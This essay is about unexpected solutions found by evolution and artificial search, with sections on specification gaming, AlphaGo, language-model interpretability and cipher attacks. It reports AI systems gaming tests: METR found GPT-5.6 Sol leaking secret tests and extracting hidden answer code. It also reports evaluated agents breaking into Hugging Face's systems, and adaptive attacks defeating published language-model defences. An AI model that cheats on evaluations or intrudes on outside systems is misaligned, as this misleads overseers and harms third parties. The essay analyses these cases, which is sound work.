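Changes that depend on each other are much harder to evolve. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have mutation A. While one animal in 100 has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. So A usually has to become common first, which it can do only if it is useful by itself. Unlike an engineer, natural selection can't add A in preparation for B, or copy an improvement from one species to another, such as from snakes to foxes.

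An observer can use these limits to predict where the results will be clumsy. Natural selection does well where each small change in a long series brings some benefit, as could have happened with the light guides, but badly where the first step towards a better design would make things worse, as it probably would for the nerve.

### Gould and Lewontin's criticism

Orgel's rule can make biologists too ready to find purposes. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this tendency in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The title refers to the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, whose dome stands on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Mosaics of the evangelists fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building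 around them. Gould and Lewontin argued that the spaces were only a by-product of putting a dome on arches, and that the artists made good use of them afterwards.

Gould and Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of making the visitor's mistake. They said these biologists divided an animal into separate traits and made up a use for each. If one story failed, the biologists tried another, and they hardly ever considered that the trait might have no use. Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who appears in the other half of the title, thought that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Biologists had suggested various uses for the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example. Gould and Lewontin replied that even if the animal used them, the legs may have become small as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged its head and back legs. A trait may also have spread by chance, or remain from an ancestor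 that needed it.

Gould and Lewontin were criticising how biologists test their ideas, and they accepted that natural selection matters a great deal. They were right that a biologist who moves on to a new story each time the last one fails will never learn that a trait has no function, because no result would make him stop looking for one.

The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), agreeing that some colleagues had been careless but arguing that asking what an organ is for had led to much of what physiologists know. He also pointed out that biologists can't prove that a trait arose by chance. They can only rule out possible functions, so they should test those first. This order seems right, and the retina is an example that supports it, since people who had decided it was badly designed had little reason to look for light guides. It still leaves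 open when biologists should stop looking for a function.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the cathedral example. He argued that something has to fill the corner between two arches and a dome, but builders knew several ways to fill it, and those at San Marco may have chosen smooth surfaces because these suit mosaics. If so, the visitor is partly right. This weakens the example more than the argument, because the claim about *Tyrannosaurus* doesn't depend on what a Venetian architect intended.

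### Telling a useful feature from a by-product

A plausible story about a part's purpose is weak evidence, since a clever biologist can make one up for almost any part. Biologists need observations that would be surprising if the part were a by-product.

One kind of evidence is a close match between a feature and the task it supposedly does. Paley noted that fish have rounder lenses than land animals, as optics requires for seeing underwater. Labin and colleagues found that the colours Müller cells carry best are close to those that the most common cones absorb best, whereas a cell that merely happened to be transparent might carry any colour well.

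A structure is also probably useful if unrelated animals have evolved the same kind of structure from different starting materials, as they have with the tapetum. A biologist should count only the separate origins, so a thousand species that inherited a trait from one ancestor are a single case.

The most direct test is to remove the part and see what happens, as Thompson did by fixing cells, but this can mislead. The RNA in Orgel's test tube had adapted to ethidium that was there anyway, so removing the ethidium would slow the RNA's multiplication even though it wasn't there to help. Thompson's unconnected cells may be similar. The search may have arranged them to adjust the delays, or it may have tuned the rest of the circuit around whatever arbitrary state they were in. Fixing them would damage the circuit in either case. To tell which happened, someone would have to check whether the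 score rose when those cells changed in earlier generations.

Removing a part can also seem harmless when the part matters. A test at one temperature would miss a part that matters only on cold days. Thompson's program also missed several cells that each had a tiny effect, although holding them all constant at once had a noticeable one.

By-product explanations should be tested too, and "I can see no use for it" gives no prediction to test. The explanation for the laryngeal nerve is that an artery causes its detour, so without the artery the nerve should run straight, as it does in people with the rare variation.

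### How a language model adds

A language model is also the product of a search. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the model so that the model predicts text better, and nobody specifies how it should do arithmetic. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They examined, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in 2024, adds 36 and 59.

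The researchers built a simplified stand-in for the model with parts that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts contributed to the answer. They then checked their findings by suppressing or strengthening the corresponding activity in the original model.

People learn at school to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add the tens. The model instead did two calculations at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate could be off by several units without changing the answer, because the nearest alternatives, 85 and 105, are ten away from 95.

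When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. An observer who believed the model's description would have been wrong about the mechanism in much the same way as one who read Thompson's circuit as ordinary logic, though with better grounds, since the answer was correct and the method described does produce it.

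The method is less alien than Thompson's circuit. People also estimate sums and check last digits, and the two routes are easy to follow once described. But the parts are also active in other kinds of text. The one that handles a 6 and a 9, for example, was active when the model had to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. An engineer might well build one adding unit and use it everywhere, but it would be hard to guess this unit's job from seeing it active in a list of references.

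The researchers acknowledge that the stand-in only approximates the real model and that their tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The tests on the original model make the account of addition fairly convincing for sums like this one, but they don't show that the model, let alone a newer one, adds longer numbers in the same way.

### A radio chip without a readable layout

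Engineers have begun to design working hardware using searches like Thompson's. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu and colleagues in Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University published a method for designing high-frequency radio chips. These chips need metal structures that guide and combine signals. Engineers usually assemble the structures from a few shapes whose behaviour they know, then adjust the sizes.

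The Princeton method treats the surface as a grid of squares, each with or without metal. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷, and simulating the electromagnetic fields of a single layout is slow. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict how a layout would behave, so that a search program could try many layouts quickly. The layouts it found look like random blotches. The group had some of the designs manufactured, and they worked.

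Sengupta told Princeton's news office that people can't really understand these structures, which can nonetheless perform better than conventional ones. But the group knows far more about its chips than anyone knows about the core of Thompson's circuit. The physics is standard, and an engineer can simulate a finished layout and compare the prediction with measurements of the real chip. Thompson's circuit used some property of its chip that no simulation included. The Princeton engineers still can't say what any one blotch does, because the signal depends on all of the metal at once.

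This makes some ordinary engineering harder. Sengupta has said that the programs also produce faulty designs, which people still have to correct. An experienced engineer may notice that one piece of a conventional layout is the wrong length, but in these layouts no piece has an obviously right length, so he has to simulate the whole structure again to see whether a change has helped.

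## Unexpected solutions found by artificial search

The Princeton researchers wanted working radio chips, and their search produced them. Other artificial searches have surprised people more, by doing something the researchers thought impossible or by scoring well without doing what the researchers wanted.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from researchers who breed designs inside computers. Most of the researchers used a method like Thompson's and scored each design with a formula called a fitness function. Their experiments are old and small by today's standards, which makes it easier to see where each researcher's expectations went wrong. Some overlooked an option open to the search. Others wrote a fitness function that rewarded something they didn't want, or ignored a feature of the surroundings because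 they thought it was irrelevant.

### Options the designer overlooked

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after a leg or motor broke. They used a simulator to evolve a wide range of gaits, so that a damaged robot could try a few to find one that still worked. To keep the gaits varied, the program sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for each combination. In one combination, all six feet touched the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed that no such gait was possible, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

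The researchers assumed that a robot walks on its feet, so walking with its feet in the air seemed impossible. They would have understood the solution immediately if somebody had suggested it. Their mistake did no harm because the program tried that case anyway. If they had excluded it to save computing time, they would have kept believing it was impossible.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm took five times as long as usual to evolve a way of reaching its targets. The researchers discovered that a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

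Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's work suggests that one reason a search and an engineer find different solutions is that a search is more likely to find those that many settings produce. They evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors that had to drive towards a light. The textbook method connects each sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot keeps turning gently towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead reached it by spinning in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, while the textbook method needs a delicate balance that few settings produce.

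Suppose that 30% of settings produce spinning and 0.1% produce the textbook method. A search that starts from 50 random settings will almost certainly include one that produces spinning, but it has only about a 5% chance of including one that produces the textbook method. Engineers don't pick settings at random, so they can go straight to the rare one they know how to explain. Spinning also had advantages they might not have expected. It still worked at high speed, and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

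### Objectives that rewarded something else

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers. Each was a long thin pole with a heavy head. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot, which had been its lowest block, high into the air.

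Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Krcah's second score closed one loophole but left another that he hadn't seen. To write a fitness function that penalises every bad solution, a designer has to think of those solutions, much as a general has to think of the ways an enemy might attack.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Nobody had written a test to check that the program returned the numbers it received, probably because any programmer knows that it should. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor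 time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time.

Artificial search can also find physical designs that experts did not expect. An evolutionary search designed a set of lenses that performed twice as well as two designs that earlier researchers had thought likely to be the best possible. One lens in the set was over 20 metres thick.

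Fixing the objective can take several attempts. Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then rose, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. He made the test inputs look like the ordinary ones, but the programs then evolved to do only some of the time the tasks that sped up copying. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

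### Surroundings the designer ignored

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge escapes. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. Bird and Layzell describe the results in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

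Layzell used ten transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches, which a computer could set to connect them in any combination. The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles a second. The computer built each circuit on the real board, took 20 readings over two milliseconds, and calculated

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest of the 20 readings, and *k* a constant. The second part of the score is highest when the frequency is steady and on target. Layzell added the first part because earlier attempts that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve until he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

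Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. But some other circuits that scored well turned out, when examined, to have a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. Nobody had supplied an aerial, so the circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board, which were connected to an open switch. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody's hand came near.

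Layzell gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below, to exclude interference from British mains electricity at 50 Hz, but he did not anticipate radio waves. The radio is also partly a case of specification gaming, because the score rewarded amplified noise, but the circuits could not have used radio waves to exploit this if there had been none in the room.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, because it formed part of the circuit.

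Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could produce a new kind of sensor like this one, because the experimenter has to specify in advance everything the simulated device can detect. That may be true of sensors, but a simulation also runs on a real computer, which its author may have forgotten to consider. In 1997, students at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student's evolved player won many games by making its first move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. Arbital jokes about a tic-tac-toe program that hires somebody to punch its opponent, and this player similarly won through an effect outside the game.

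### Move 37

The most famous surprise of this kind came from AlphaGo, a far stronger program made by the company now called Google DeepMind. It plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players generally believed a stone would give away too much territory along the side. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, said on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played the move.

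AlphaGo learned from human games before it began to play against itself, so it could estimate how likely a person was to choose each move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It played the move anyway because it was searching for the move most likely to win.

A 1 in 10,000 move is less unusual than it sounds. Suppose a position has 250 legal moves, and the program gives 100 of them a 1 in 10,000 chance each of being played by a person. The chance that a person plays one of those 100 is then 1%. At that rate, someone who takes 100 turns in a game will make about one such move per game, and it will usually be a blunder. Move 37 was remarkable because it was also good. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.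 So at least one of the best players in the world could also find a move that people almost never play.

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. Kasparov reacted differently to Deep Blue in 1997. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that the program's play in their second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. His error was in explaining moves that had already been played. He didn't believe the program could have produced them, so he looked for someone else who could have.

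### How Go players changed

Human players soon had strong programs to study. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect on their play using more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. They counted a smaller difference as a better decision.

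Go players' decisions improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then improved sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also became more inventive. In each game, the researchers found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. Such moves tend to come later every year because more games are on record, but they suddenly began to come earlier after Go programs arrived.

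New moves also improved. Before 2016, a move that broke with every earlier game scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar move, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so new moves were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points.

The data suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves without understanding them. Move quality still rose when Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. It also rose among moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

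*Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison that helps to show that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. However, a program judged the quality of the moves, so players who had only learned to copy the moves that programs rate highly would appear to have improved somewhat. I doubt this explains much, because the moves these programs rate highly win games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, at 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. Taken literally, that difference would give the best human about one win in 1,600 games.

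So for decades, professionals had failed to play good moves that they could understand and use. They had probably considered some of these moves and rejected them because players traditionally thought they were bad, just as Schelling's planners rejected contingencies that looked strange.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from only the rules by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* whether AlphaZero used concepts that the best human players didn't know but could learn.

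AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a pattern in those numbers that was stronger along the line of play it chose than along lines it rejected. In mathematical terms, they looked for the list of weights **v** with the smallest total size for which

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ describes the position in the chosen line and **z**⁻ the position in a rejected one. (For ideas that AlphaZero was avoiding, they reversed the inequality.) They kept a pattern only if positions that illustrated it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero to improve, and if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

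Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving patterns. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

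In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gives up his queen for two less valuable pieces. White then stands better, but he would be losing if Black's pawn had not moved. The grandmasters could appreciate plans like this after seeing them, and one called an idea very nice but hard to spot. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles in a group had in common.

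Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have scored better partly because the lesson prompted them to look for odd moves. The researchers had also already discarded every pattern that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's ideas can be taught, but not what share.

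### Gaming a test in 2026

Specification gaming has persisted as programs have become more capable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

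The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR relied on other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

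Unlike GenProg, which had no access to its users' intentions, GPT-5.6 Sol could read its instructions, so an explicit rule against a trick might stop it from using that trick. METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. In July 2026, unintended behaviour during an OpenAI evaluation affected another company when the agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

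A search has much less room for such tricks when its users can check the answer completely. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best, had found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. A mathematician can expand all 48 products and confirm that they add up to the right answer, though this doesn't show how a person might have thought of the method. Others soon produced a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

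### Ordinary results and rediscoveries

These stories can't show how often artificial searches surprise people. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions, none of which described experiments that went as expected. Their paper concludes that surprise is common in digital evolution, but that conclusion needs a survey measuring how common it is, which the paper also suggests. Published papers are biased in the other direction, because researchers who find a loophole usually fix it and report only the final experiment.

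Stories also become exaggerated in retelling. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* says that Bird and Layzell's system settled on a reliable signal almost indistinguishable from that of an engineer's oscillator, and that the board contained no oscillating circuit. The original paper reports that some circuits produced a weak, fluctuating signal and that half the runs produced real oscillators. Even Lehman and colleagues, who set out to check their facts, write that Thompson's circuit worked only at his laboratory's temperature, but Thompson reported occasional flickers outside that range.

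According to Arbital, a program can produce most of these results by searching where people find it hard to look, without being better than people at the overall task. GenProg, for example, found that returning an empty list passed its tests, but it was still much worse at programming than the people who wrote them.

Artificial searches also often rediscover solutions that people already use. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He wrote a program that rewarded a flat top, low weight and the ability to stand up under a load, and one of its designs was the ordinary four-legged table. AlphaZero had seen no human chess games, yet during training it often played each of the 12 openings most popular with human players. The computer scientist John Koza evolved circuits from standard electrical parts and repeatedly got designs that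 engineers had already patented, including a ladder-shaped filter that George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917.

Koza's circuits and Layzell's radio came from similar methods. Koza's program worked with simulated parts that behaved as textbooks describe, while Layzell's could use anything that affected the board. This difference may largely explain why one search repeated engineers' work and the other produced something no engineer would have drawn. If so, an observer can better predict a search's results when he knows the search is limited to the options he has himself.

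Go allows a rough measure of how much human players had found on their own. After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". That seems too harsh, given that professionals chose KataGo's top-ranked move about 40% of the time. Over the past 300 years, human moves have also increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match has risen steeply since 2017, when people could copy such programs, but copying can't explain the earlier rise. The version that beat Ke Jie had also missed a good deal, since it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11 a few months later.

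## Codebreakers, attackers and enemy planners who were underrated

Go players learned what they had missed because the programs that beat them played in public. A codebreaker who breaks a cipher has good reason to keep it secret, so the people who use the cipher may keep trusting it for years. They have to decide whether anyone could break it before they rely on it, and often their only evidence is that its designer tried to break it and failed.

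### Why a designer's own test proves little

Schneier's law is that anyone can make a cipher he cannot break himself. The writer Cory Doctorow named it in 2004 after Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, but the idea is older. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier quotes the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who observed in 1864 that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of deciphering believes he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier himself complains that people who fail to break their own cipher take this as evidence that nobody could.

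Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, underestimated codebreakers as a student in the early 1970s. He devised a scheme that added a stream of random-looking numbers to the message, and he thought that not even a government with huge resources could read the result. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in simple codebreaking. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* suggests that designers like him picture an opponent who looks at a page of meaningless letters and gives up, rather than one who badly wants to read the message and will keep trying.

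A rough calculation shows how little a designer learns from failing to break his own cipher. Suppose 80% of new ciphers have a flaw, and a designer has a 10% chance of finding a flaw if his cipher has one. If he looks and finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only to 78%. If 50 outsiders, each with the same 10% chance, search independently and also find nothing, it falls to about 2%. Real analysts learn the same methods from the same books, so their searches overlap and the true figure would be higher. But their failure to find a flaw is still much stronger evidence than 50 more failed attempts by the designer, who would probably make the same assumptions every time.

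Repairing each flaw as it appears does little to show that a cryptographic system is secure. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks. His fourth has stood for a month. Few people would want to drive over it, because they know only that it lacks the faults that brought down the other three.

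Ordinary testing can't show that a cipher is secure. A user can encrypt and decrypt a file to check that the program works, but Schneier points out in *Security in the Real World* that this doesn't show whether anyone else can read the file. A secure cipher must withstand every attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

Schneier later described his law as an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, but that description fits only some cases. His original wording covers everyone from "the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer". An excellent cryptographer may judge his own ability accurately and still be wrong about his cipher, because other people will find weaknesses he missed.

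### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret setting that its users can change. A designer who follows this rule assumes that a spy has already stolen the plans, so he doesn't have to guess whether that will happen.

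The principle also makes outside testing possible, because a designer who doesn't rely on a cipher's design being secret can publish it and invite other people to attack it. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, advises using only published methods that have survived wide analysis. His cautionary example is the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a standard for electricity networks that uses non-standard encryption. After Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves analysed the encryption, Schneier called it laughably bad.

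Before outsiders have tested a cipher, a buyer can at least ask which ciphers its designer has broken. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, told Zimmermann that he would never trust a cipher designed by someone who had not first spent a long time cracking codes. Zimmermann replied that hardly anyone in the commercial world met this standard. Snow agreed and said that this made the NSA's job much easier.

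Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the enemy knows, but a designer also has to estimate how hard the enemy will work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual assumption in modern security research that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. German cryptographers in the Second World War expected the enemy to capture their Enigma machines and learn the design, so they relied on the keys. They were much less careful about how much computing power the enemy might have.

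### How the Allies read Enigma

The German navy adopted Enigma in 1926, and the army soon followed. When an operator pressed a key, current passed through three wired wheels to a reflector, returned through the wheels and lit up a different letter. At least one wheel turned with every keystroke, so the substitution kept changing. The main military models also had a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. In *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history of Enigma's defeat, Ratcliff reports that the manufacturer advertised over 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter typed.

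An attacker did not have to try them all. Otto Buggisch, a German army cryptographer, listed the machine's weaknesses, one of which was that an enemy could set out all the alphabets that the wheels produced without the plugboard. The army's machine used three wheels from a set of five, which allowed 60 arrangements, and each arrangement ran through 26 × 26 × 25 positions. That makes

60 × 26² × 25 = 1,014,000

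alphabets. This is far too many for a clerk with a pencil, but not for a machine built to check them.

Such a machine needed a crib, a guess at some of the words in a message. The reflector made cribs easier to place because it kept Enigma from encrypting any letter as itself. A codebreaker could slide a 25-letter guess along the message and reject every position where the two had the same letter in the same place. With random letters, this rules out about 62% of positions (1 − (25/26)²⁵). Arbital points out that the reflector made the machine both more complicated and easier to break.

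Polish codebreakers worked out the wiring of the Enigma machine's wheels in the 1930s from intercepted signals and a few documents from a spy. They then linked several sets of wheels to make "bombes", electromechanical devices that checked possible solutions much faster than people could. As war approached, they gave their methods to the British and French, and the first British bombes began operating at Bletchley Park in 1940. German units sometimes had to send the same order word for word in several keys, so codebreakers who had read it in one key could use the text to help break the others. In mid-November 1944, Bletchley Park reported reading 77% of the German air force's traffic and 18% of the army's.

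### The attack German reviewers thought impractical

After conquering Poland in 1939, the Germans quickly found evidence of the Polish success, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an article for the National Security Agency. They found decrypted German messages and learned that two mathematics students had been drawing unusually large salaries. Cryptographers reviewed Enigma and correctly saw that operators were enciphering each message's starting position twice, which could sometimes reveal the key. But exploiting this weakness would require either a special machine or a long punch-card operation, and the reviewers doubted that the Poles had carried out such a large task. They changed the procedure anyway and, as a further precaution, increased the number of letter pairs that the plugboard swapped.

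German reviewers later came just as close to the British method. According to the US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), they knew by 1943 that someone with a suitable crib could in theory solve the army's Enigma. In 1944 a naval lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, described how to do it with 70,000 punched cards. The agency estimated that ten sorting machines could have tested one crib a day using his method.

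By July 1944, the British had been using machines called bombes to help break Enigma for four years. A German naval report that month accepted that the enemy might solve even the navy's more complicated Enigma, but only with an "extraordinary mechanical outlay". The report said that a suitable machine was conceivable, but the Germans had none available or planned because the question did not seem important enough to justify building something so difficult.

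The Army Security Agency blamed a "lack of imagination" about what fast machinery could do. This is only partly fair, since Frowein and the naval reviewers had thought of the attack and mainly underestimated how much effort the Allies would put into it. But the reviewers also worked from theory and never tried to break real messages, as a modern red team would. The agency thought they had therefore missed insights that come from practice, such as how regularly a patient analyst can find cribs. They underestimated their opponents' search because they had the right general idea but didn't know the steps that made it work every day.

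*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) shows that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers. In 1939 one of the codebreakers, Erich Hüttenhain, examined a new teleprinter cipher that the army considered secure and found that he could solve it from a hundred letters. Weierud and Zabell blame the way Germany used such people, not a lack of talent. Six agencies did this work, and they cooperated very little.

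According to *Search for Security*, a study of the German navy's investigations, officers blamed continuing submarine losses on Allied agents and, above all, on superior Allied radar and location equipment. They underrated Allied codebreaking and credited its results to Allied engineers. The Allies encouraged this mistake by letting commanders act on a decrypted message only if another source, such as a prisoner or a radio bearing, could account for what they knew. As a result, some of the evidence that now seems to prove the codes were broken had another reasonable explanation at the time.

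In August 1943 the U-boat command recorded a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma signals. Little happened as a result, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book. Meyer disputes the usual view that the Germans suspected nothing, citing restrictions on sending secret orders by Enigma, new procedures on submarines and studies of how a traitor might give away keys. These measures suggest growing suspicion, but most of them guarded against betrayal or capture, which were not the main threat.

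The Germans already had a better defence, a reflector that operators could rewire. The German air force began using it in 1945, which made the existing bombes obsolete for the messages it protected. The German army had decided that it was too much trouble. The Army Security Agency believed that if all the services had adopted it, only a trickle of solutions would have remained, and even that would eventually have dried up.

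Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's codebreaking service, still maintained in 1970 that the Allies had not regularly read Enigma. He argued, among other things, that they would never have kept such a triumph secret. They had by then kept it secret for 25 years, and Britain admitted it only in 1974.

### Published defences for classifiers

Some machine learning researchers have counted how often designers are wrong about their own defences. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs, for example by naming the animal in a photograph. An attacker can sometimes fool it by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences against this, usually with tests showing that they work.

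In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven had a similar weakness, and attacks adapted to it defeated six of them completely and one partly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this result among several like it. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded all ten detection methods they tested in 2017, and a team that included Carlini later broke all 13 of the defences it chose from 2018 to 2020. In the most recent large test, Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 language-model defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

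Altogether, attackers who adapted to the defence beat 42 of the 44. The 2018 count is better evidence than the others of how often designers are wrong, because it took a conference's defences as a group. Researchers who choose their own targets may pick ones they expect to break, and failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones. Still, seven out of nine is a high rate for work that had just passed expert review.

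The designers had tested their defences, many of them against real attacks, but they often used attacks invented before the defence existed. A defence that stops all of those attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied how it works.

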